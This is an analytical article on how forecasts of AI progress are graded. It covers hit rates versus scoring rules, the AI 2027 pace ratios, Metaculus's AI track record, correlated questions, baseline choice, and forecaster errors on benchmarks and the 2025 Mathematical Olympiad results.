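Amodei gave no probability, so no proper scoring rule can grade his prediction. To supply one, Redwood Research read "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months. That leaves 35% for failure, so a rival who had given failure 70% would have beaten his log score by ln(0.70/0.35), or 0.69 nats. If he had meant a 40% chance, the difference would be only 0.15 nats, so the result depends mostly on a number he never stated.

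Graders usually count hits instead. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. By July 2026, it had graded 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, with 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses.

- Counting only full hits, the rate is 31/59, or 53%.
- With half credit for partials, it is (31 + 4)/59, or 59%.

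The 2026 edition added ten predictions from the year before, with 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. The overall hit rate is now 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. For those ten alone, half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%, so the partials add more to the score than the hits do.

A grade of "partial" can hide a miss when a prediction has two parts and the easier one comes true. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 elections. The prediction was graded partial because the opposition became a campaign issue, but the grade came out before November's midterm elections, so leaving the prediction open would have been more accurate. The report also features the prediction on a page about calls it got right.

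Predictions graded as full hits need checking too. One predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. It was graded a hit because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached first place on a leaderboard for web development. The published explanation includes the caveat that this was a lead on one kind of task, which at least gives readers a basis for disagreeing with the grade.

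The State of AI Report argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unlikely events. That may well be true, but nobody can check it without probabilities. If partials count as misses, 31 of the 59 predictions were correct. With those results, the report would look well calibrated if it had given each prediction a 55% chance (a mean Brier score of 0.25), and badly overconfident if it had given each one 90% (a score of 0.39).

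The easiest way to raise a hit rate is to make safe claims. Suppose Ana makes ten predictions that are each 95% likely, such as "OpenAI will release a new model within a year", and nine come true. Chloe makes ten predictions that other forecasters each give a 20% chance, and four come true. Ana has the higher hit rate, but Chloe probably knew something the other forecasters didn't. A grader can allow for this by asking independent forecasters for a probability when each claim is made, then checking whether the claimant's predictions come true more often than those probabilities imply.

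Hit rates also depend on who chooses the claims. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions and has found one hit among the five settled so far. Taylor grades twelve predictions about 2025 and rates only one as fully correct, the AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of the year. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so the sample doesn't represent forecasters in general. Only one of the twelve predictions included a numerical probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That prediction's Brier score is 0.36.

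### Measuring the pace of a scenario

A long scenario is almost certain to get some details wrong, so a hit rate is a poor way to grade it. *AI 2027*, which Eli Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others and published in April 2025, describes AI progress through 2027. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during that year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland points out that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely.

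AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June. The real increase therefore took about six months, compared with two or three in the scenario, which gives a ratio between a third and a half. Lifland later gave the project's figure as 44%, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

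For a benchmark, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. If progress is treated as linear, that is 2.5/13, or 19%, of the predicted pace.

A forecast's grade can depend more on which version of the forecast is used for comparison than on the measured result. METR's time horizon for coding, at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The project reports both figures.

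Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The 15 ratios have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%. Their headline figure is about 65%.

The two methods can give different results because some categories contain more predictions than others. Suppose that all seven predictions about computing power are on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are progressing at half the predicted pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%, while the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

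This choice changes the projected dates for superintelligence. In the scenario, the leap to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would end about a year earlier. The project's own adjusted dates are mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects the pace to fall as growth in computing power slows.

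Second Thoughts checked the weighting from outside the project. It argued that the most important metric was "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, and that uplift was at 17% of the predicted pace, while the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. It used the project's own ratios, so it didn't check the individual grades.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% reflected a mistake about the starting point. He and his coauthors had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Suppose they had predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.6, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Measured from the assumed start, the gain is 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17%. Measured from the true start, it is 0.25 out of 0.3, or 83%. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point, which is fair about the speed of progress. But AI was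 still helping researchers less than they had predicted, and a single ratio can't describe both the error in speed and the error in level.

Averaging can hide a large difference even within one category. Second Thoughts quoted 80% for revenue, but Lifland explained that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of schedule, with valuation, which was at 44%. Revenue alone must therefore have been at about 116%.

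A second grading in August 2026 found a faster pace. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they are combined, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. Revenue and valuations had continued to rise since the first grading. But the team had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and some predictions on computing power, so part of the increase may come from the change in metrics. Calculating both ratios on the same predictions would separate the two effects.

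Self-grading seems to have made the team candid about numbers but more lenient with descriptive predictions. They chose a headline figure below the simple average, and they admit that China hasn't merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Lifland, who set the scoring method and decided outcomes for AI Digest's survey on 2025, also stayed anonymous on its leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project. But the graders accepted the "spirit" of the prediction that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace apps Slack and Teams, without much evidence of such use. In the August update, the team calls its prediction about public interest in AI its biggest error and asks whether another measure would have been better. It may have been, but replacing only the measures that went badly would always make the record look better.

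Second Thoughts also argues that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower change make much the same predictions until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear sooner but will be hard to interpret without care. The ratios so far come from 2025 and the first half of 2026, before the scenario's sudden acceleration, so they are weak evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

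## Judging whether a track record shows skill

Anyone can score probability forecasts once the outcomes are known, but it is harder to tell whether a good score comes from skill, luck or easy questions. Metaculus' forecasts about AI are a useful test case because, in 2023, people who had looked at much the same record disagreed about whether it was better than guessing.

### Was Metaculus better than chance?

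In March 2023, an analysis of Metaculus' published scores found that the Community Prediction had a mean Brier score of 0.126 on all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 on those in the category "artificial intelligence". Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the analysis described the AI forecasts as close to random. About 36.5% of the events in that category had happened, and someone who entered that figure on every question would have scored 0.232, about the same as the Community Prediction. Forecasts made long before the outcome did worse, with a score of 0.254 a year ahead, though this figure rests on only 13 questions.

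Metaculus replied two months later on the EA Forum that the analysis had missed some of its AI questions because they were in categories with different names. Across all the categories, the crowd scored 0.207 on the 64 yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. On the 88 numerical questions, Metaculus compared the crowd with a flat forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range.

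| Community Prediction on | Measure | Crowd | Naive baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI category | Brier score | 0.237 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 5% |
| All 64 yes-or-no AI questions | Brier score | 0.207 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 17% |
| All 88 numerical AI questions | CRPS | 0.096 | 0.172 (flat forecast) | 44% |

Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. The scores alone can't show this, because the CRPS, the score used for numerical questions, covers many easy thresholds. For example, if the best score on benchmark X is 72%, everyone knows it won't be below 40% next year.

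Metaculus also objected to calling 0.207 "near chance". A forecaster who knew the exact odds would still expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question with a probability between about 30% and 70%. The crowd's score could therefore reflect real skill on hard questions, and Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the uncertainty a better forecaster could have removed.

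Metaculus was judging its own record, so a reader cited a conflict of interest and asked for the data and analysis. One of the analysts pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code. Metaculus planned further studies but doesn't seem to have published a later count of its AI questions, so these figures cover only outcomes known by May 2023.

### What Metaculus' simulation tests

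Metaculus ran a simulation to find out how much luck could affect the score. It treated the crowd's average forecast on each of the 64 questions as the true probability, used those probabilities to draw a random Yes or No for each question, and calculated the Brier score. It repeated this many times. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated by construction.

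A simpler case shows why. Suppose the crowd gives each of 64 events a 25% chance, and that is each event's true probability. On average, 16 events happen and the Brier score is 0.1875. But there is about a 23% chance that 19 or more happen, which makes the score worse than 0.207.

The simulation shows that 0.207 is compatible with good calibration. Metaculus also argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. This doesn't follow, because if half of all events happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

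The simulation can also miss a bias. Suppose Ben gives every event a 40% chance and only 30% of them happen. The simulation, which treats his forecasts as true, would predict a Brier score of 0.24. His actual score would be 0.22, better than predicted, because events he thought unlikely were even less likely than he said. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), an earlier study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found a similar pattern. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected from a perfectly calibrated crowd. Yet the median forecasts implied that 17.5 of 41 developments would happen, and only 11 did.

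To test whether chance could explain the crowd's score of 0.207, suppose Ben knows nothing about AI and randomly enters either 25% or 75% on each of the 64 questions. To score 0.207 or better, he can be on the wrong side of 50% at most 18 times. The probability of that is less than 1 in 2,000, so random bold guesses are a poor explanation of the crowd's score.

We can be less sure that the crowd beats someone who always says 50%. With forecasts like Ben's, a score of 0.207 over 64 questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.028. The crowd's lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% is about one and a half times that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence is stronger for the numerical questions. Metaculus resampled those results and found less than a 0.1% chance of a score as bad as the flat forecast's.

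### Questions that move together

These calculations assume the questions are independent. AI questions often aren't, because one strong model can raise the best score on ten benchmarks in a single day. A forecaster who expected slow progress would then get all ten questions wrong for the same reason.

If n results each have variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

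(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent questions, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as reducing the number of questions to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 64 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 64/13.6, or about five.

| Correlation | 64 questions count as | 1,000 questions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
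| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

The effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, so an organiser can't solve the problem by asking hundreds more questions of the same kind. A small effective number also makes luck a much more plausible explanation for a good score. To get his lucky score, Ben had to be wrong on fewer than 30% of the questions. With about five independent questions, that means at most one wrong answer, which random guessing achieves 19% of the time.

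The 0.2 figure is only an illustration. The true correlation for Metaculus's 64 questions is probably lower, since they also cover laws, funding and export bans. Correlation also matters less when a forecaster's errors point in different directions. If Ana expects faster progress than her rivals on half the benchmarks and slower progress on the other half, a strong new model will improve her score on some and lower it on others.

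Even a weak correlation between questions can change a conclusion. Dillon calculated that if the 41 developments were independent and the crowd's median probabilities were right, there was only a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer would happen, which would be good evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. With a correlation of 0.05, the chance rises to roughly 12%. Dillon warned that the questions were probably correlated and called the evidence weak.

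Some questions depend on the same news, such as those about one benchmark or one company's releases. An analyst can partly account for this by grouping such questions and resampling whole groups instead of single questions to see how much the average score varies.

### The Open Philanthropy tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, looking from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, all of them numerical. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. The Metaculus Prediction weights forecasters by their track records.

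The forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701, compared with an average of 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A flat forecast scores 0, and higher is better. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one, but that percentage doesn't measure how much better they were.

Even the 70% is weak evidence about skill. In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus employee gave the example of forecasting the sum of two dice. A flat forecast gives all 11 possible sums the same probability. A perfect forecast gives more than that to the sums from 5 to 9, and less to the rest. The total falls between 5 and 9 in 24 of 36 cases, so the best possible forecast beats the flat one only two-thirds of the time.

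The same commenter thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the outcome, while forecasters on most Metaculus questions can keep updating until much later. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. The tournament's questions may also have been harder, or may have attracted less careful forecasts despite the prize money. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with top forecasters and AI safety experts, had a mean log score of 1.766, but on only 11 numerical questions.

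The mean of 0.701 also depends heavily on a few questions. Four of the 69 account for about half of the total score. Two of these four asked about the record score in Montezuma's Revenge, and the outcome fell exactly on the lower edge of the allowed range, where the crowd's forecast had a very high probability density. Removing all four lowers the mean to 0.37. Two other questions, about the performance per dollar of graphics chips, scored −8.07 and −5.67 because prices soared. Removing only those two raises the mean to 0.93.

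To look for bias, Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If an outcome fell at the 90th percentile, for example, the crowd had given a 90% chance to a lower value. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles. Across all 69 questions, the spread was even enough that a statistical test found no bias. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could easily be chance.

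| Question | Crowd's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on COCO, a test of finding objects in images, January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Best score on PASCAL-Context, a test of labelling parts of images, February 2023 | 63.6 | 68.9 |
| Papers on natural language processing, year to January 2022 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
| Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip, January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

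This suggests that AI improved faster on tests than forecasters expected, while attention and investment lagged behind. Prieto doubts that reading, partly because some of the measures have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions were partly about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and include some top machines with no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Forecasters got the chip questions wrong because of supply problems after Covid-19 and demand from cryptocurrency miners, neither of which lasted.

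The 32 benchmark questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they covered only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates. On average, the outcome fell at the 63rd percentile of the crowd's forecasts. Treating all 32 questions as independent gives a 95% interval from about the 52nd to the 74th percentile, just above the 50th percentile that an unbiased forecast would average. Averaging within each measure first leaves 13 results and widens the interval to about the 45th to the 79th percentile, so the data no longer rule out an unbiased crowd, although underestimation is still the more likely explanation.

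Prieto was 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, but expected forecasters to have learned from this. Most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. AI Digest's later survey about 2025 doesn't show the same pattern. According to AI Futures Project, its aggregate forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

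Forecasts can also be unbiased but too confident. Of 16 numerical AI questions Dillon examined, eight came out faster or less safe than Metaculus predicted, and eight slower or safer. But only two outcomes fell in the middle half of their forecast distributions, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight.

Prieto found no link between the log score and how far ahead people had forecast. The estimated change in score per day was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002. At the ends of that interval, forecasts made 22 months ahead would score about 1.1 higher or lower than those made four months ahead, a difference larger than the mean score itself. The tournament therefore can't show that AI is as easy to forecast two years ahead as four months ahead.

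The score didn't depend on the number of forecasters either. Each question had between 25 and 100, and Prieto thinks that with so many, adding more probably no longer helped. A crowd of five might well have scored worse.

### When only the early events have happened

Questions about when something will happen create a different problem, because they can resolve early only if the event comes early. Suppose 50 AI achievements are each equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and a crowd correctly forecasts this, giving each a median of five years. After two years, about ten will have happened, on average one year after the questions opened. An analyst who looks only at those ten will conclude that the crowd's dates were four years too late on average, even though the crowd gave the correct probabilities.

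Dillon examined 41 questions about when particular AI events would happen. Only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date and five before the date by which the crowd had given the event a 25% chance of happening. These results are weaker evidence that AI progress surprised forecasters than they seem, because most of the 41 questions had long horizons and slower events hadn't had time to happen.

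To correct for this, Dillon included the unresolved questions and compared the crowd's probability that each event would happen by the date of the analysis with whether it did.

| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The probabilities in the last three rows imply that between 5.75 and 8.5 of those 11 events should have happened, but four did. If anything, the crowd expected events too soon, the opposite of what the resolved questions alone suggested. The sample is tiny, and commenters thought that one of the unresolved events in the last row had probably happened, which would make the total five.

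Delays in settling questions can distort the count too. The person who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he hadn't. If easy cases get settled first, the resolved questions are again a biased sample.

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a milder form of the problem. Only a Yes can come early, so a count of resolved questions made before the deadline includes too many Yes answers. An analyst can avoid this by selecting questions by their scheduled deadline instead of the day they resolved. Most of the Open Philanthropy questions were about a value on a fixed date, so they don't have this problem.

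### Choosing a naive baseline

A flat forecast's score depends on the range that the question writer chose. Suppose the best score on benchmark X is 72% and rises to 86%. A flat forecast from 0% to 100% has a CRPS of 21.3 percentage points. The record can't fall, so the writer could have started the range at 72%, and a flat forecast from 72% to 100% has a CRPS of 2.3 points. If Chloe's CRPS is 3 points, she did much better than the first flat forecast but worse than the second.

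Metaculus' 0.172 and the 70% in Prieto's analysis both come from comparisons with flat forecasts. Prieto had assumed that no better baseline was available for these questions, but accepted the dice example's point that forecasters should have to beat a more informed baseline if one exists.

Most AI questions have at least two simple baselines against which to judge a forecast. "No change" assumes that the current value will persist, and a trend line assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Suppose the best score on benchmark X was 60%, 66% and 72% at the end of the past three years. Chloe forecasts 76% for next year, and the outcome is 79%. Her forecast is off by 3 points, which is closer than "no change" (72%, off by 7) but not as close as the trend line (78%, off by 1).

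| Forecast | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 72% | 7 points |
| Chloe | 76% | 3 points |
| Trend line | 78% | 1 point |

Chloe's error is less than half that of a "no change" forecast, but larger than that of a straight line extended from past results. To compare these baselines fairly with a probability distribution, an analyst should give them a spread too, perhaps based on how far similar predictions missed in earlier years. Near the top of a scale, the trend baseline also needs to flatten out, because a straight line will eventually predict a score above 100%.

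Neither baseline, "no change" or a continued trend, is always harder to beat. On the tournament's COCO and PASCAL-Context questions, the new records were roughly in line with several years of steady progress, and the crowd's forecasts were too close to the current record. But "no change" would have been right on WikiSQL, a test of turning plain questions into database queries. The crowd's median forecast for February 2023 was 91.6%, and the best score was still 87.8%, as it had been in June 2021. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, trend lines beat individual forecasters.

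For yes-or-no questions, the usual alternative to a 50% baseline is the base rate, the share of similar events that happened in the past. Of the 41 developments in Dillon's set, 11 happened. A forecaster who gave each one a 35% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.203, the same as the Metaculus crowd. She could have chosen 35% knowing only that well under half of such developments usually happen by their deadlines. Organisers should publish baseline forecasts before the questions open and score them alongside the entrants, because an analyst who has seen the outcomes can pick whichever baseline suits her argument.

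## How forecasters did on benchmarks and mathematics, 2021 to 2025

Prieto suspected that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress in the Open Philanthropy tournament, but there was little evidence. Forecasters made larger errors in two other contests from the same period, the Hypermind contest of August 2021 and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the Hypermind contest for his research group.

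### Four benchmarks in 2021

Steinhardt asked for forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and a model has to produce each answer instead of choosing from a list. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something-Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well a model classifies small pictures subtly altered to fool it.

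Forecasters in the contest predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark as of 30 June 2022. When the contest opened, the best score was 6.9%. Computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
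| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Upper tail, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Lower tail, inside the interval |

If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the four outcomes independent, the chance of two or more falling outside their 90% intervals would have been about 5%. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because MATH and MMLU both test language models, and their scores tend to rise together.

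Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. They had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, and their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, so models reached the actual score about three years earlier than expected. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised by how high the 2025 forecast was. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but hardly any had recorded numerical predictions. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

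The size of the error depended heavily on the settlement date. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, and Google published the result on 30 June, the day the question settled. The best score before that was about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the 12.7% forecast look slightly too optimistic. But it would also have made the forecasters look more accurate than they were, since their median for June 2023 was only 21%.

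The crowd did better than a "no change" forecast on both language benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. The best MMLU score was 44% when the benchmark came out in September 2020, and Planned Obsolescence gives the same figure for 2021. A forecast of 44% would have missed by 23.5 points, while the crowd missed by 10.4. On MATH, a "no change" forecast would have missed by 43.4 points, while the crowd missed by 37.6.

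### Low pay and limited software

Steinhardt considered several possible reasons for the forecasters' errors. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the $5,000 for each benchmark averaged about $80 a person, or $20 for each of the four dates. Few people will spend days on research for that. Hypermind's cap on the width of some distributions could also have pushed outcomes outside the intervals. The entrants, who mostly forecast geopolitics, may also not have been good at forecasting AI.

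The software's cap on the width of forecasts doesn't explain the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, considered his own MATH forecast poor and hadn't used the maximum width allowed. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but thought it 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap is a better explanation for the error on MMLU, where Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that, without it, the outcome would have fallen inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's.

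Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They used software that placed no limit on the distribution. They gave roughly a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, so they must have thought such a score in 2022 much less likely.

This is a good answer to the complaints about pay, software and knowledge of AI, but only for MATH, since it comes from one group's forecast of one benchmark. Steinhardt later conceded that the forecasters he got through Hypermind didn't seem especially good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough. The next year's results suggest he was right about that too.

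### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he compared them with other forecasters' predictions. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself.

| Forecaster | Forecast date | MATH: 69.6% | MMLU: 86.4% |
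|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 17 July 2022 | His 41st percentile | His 66th percentile |
| Metaculus' crowd | 17 July 2022 | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher forecast | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher forecast |
| Hypermind | 14 August 2022 | Inside a fairly narrow range | Far above the range |

Steinhardt judged Metaculus slightly better than himself because its forecasts were higher than his, and he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. Hypermind did best on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still contained the outcome. Its MMLU forecast was very poor, with a July median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news and could have read his published forecasts.

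An entrant in both this contest and the 2022 tournament thought that Hypermind's forecasters were less informed, and that the site may have drawn them towards low numbers by displaying the current score. The entrant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People with the best information about a benchmark may be unable to use it, so even a good public crowd will lack some of what AI companies know.

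The rules also affected the MATH outcome. The researchers who reached 69.6% also had a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data the question disallowed. If it had counted, the outcome would probably have been above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. Six weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, and readers disagreed about whether Metaculus' rules allowed that.

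Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This was harder because the tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. He used Metaculus' forecasts from August 2023 as a stand-in for the 2024 outcomes, reasoning that they drew on an extra year of news. If Metaculus' forecast had matched a group's, it would have given a 5% chance to a score above that group's 95th percentile.

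| Group | Metaculus' chance of a higher MATH score | Metaculus' chance of a higher MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast given |

The experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He attributed the difference to practice, because most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow. In his final ranking, he placed Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind.

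Steinhardt graded himself on two questions, and he judged two of the groups by how far they disagreed with a third. Sarma and colleagues also conclude from his results that machine-learning researchers improved between the first year and the second while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The researchers' improvement is doubtful. Steinhardt explains that the expert "forecasts" he had in mind in the first year were informal conversations, while the second year's were written probabilities from people who had chosen to enter a contest. Different people answering more carefully could produce the same improvement.

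### The 2022 tournament's AI questions

The tournament's 169 participants worked in teams. They forecast individually, discussed the questions, revised their numbers and wrote joint summaries of the main arguments. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the forecasts record what participants expected just before language models became famous.

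The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Four of the AI questions stand out. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in the table, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
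| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These numbers make the forecasts look worse than they were. On the three benchmarks, they are presumably the probabilities that people gave to a score at least as high as the actual score. If so, the outcome sets the threshold, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 50% over many questions, so a single figure of 20% would be unremarkable. The experts' figures would put the QuALITY outcome only slightly above the middle of their distribution.

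The averages for these three benchmarks alone are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have less than a 1% chance of an average as low as the superforecasters', and a 12% chance of one as low as the experts'. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single question, and the chances would be 12% and 30%. The actual chances are somewhere in between, since the same language models set the records on several benchmarks. There is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but much less evidence that the experts did.

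Experts gave the higher probability on all four questions, which fits Steinhardt's earlier ranking of the two groups. This agreement is reassuring because Steinhardt had to rely on Metaculus' forecasts, while the institute could use the outcomes. The 38 questions included others about AI, so these four are not the tournament's whole record on AI.

### What counted as a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school pupils try to solve six difficult problems. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet matched a gold medallist's score. OpenAI then announced that an experimental model had done so. *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

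*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result the following Monday. OpenAI said that its model had worked under the same rules as the student contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. A Google DeepMind researcher and a former OpenAI executive questioned whether OpenAI's claim was valid, and according to The Sizzle, the head of the Olympiad was also unenthusiastic about it. All the models failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems earned perfect scores a year later.

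Whether AI "won a gold medal" depends on the definition, because the Olympiad gives its medals to pupils and the companies only tested their systems on the same problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's chart shows when forecasters expected AI to "win a gold medal", while its text describes "gold-level performance". Its summary treats the event as having happened in July 2025 but doesn't quote the resolution criteria or identify which company's announcement settled the question.

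A strict reading, requiring a medal from the organisers, would leave the question open. Counting an equivalent score seems closer to what most forecasters would have understood, and on that reading Google's result supports a Yes even for someone who distrusts OpenAI's. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also requires the system to be open source. The July results didn't meet that condition, so the question was still open in September 2025, with an estimate of August 2026.

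Forecasters had predicted the year of the first gold medal, so the 2.3% and 8.6% are also subject to the bias towards early events described in the previous section. The result is still surprising, but a fair test would also include every date question whose event hadn't happened by then.

### Why the two groups tied overall

The experts did better on the four AI outcomes, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles of participants. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

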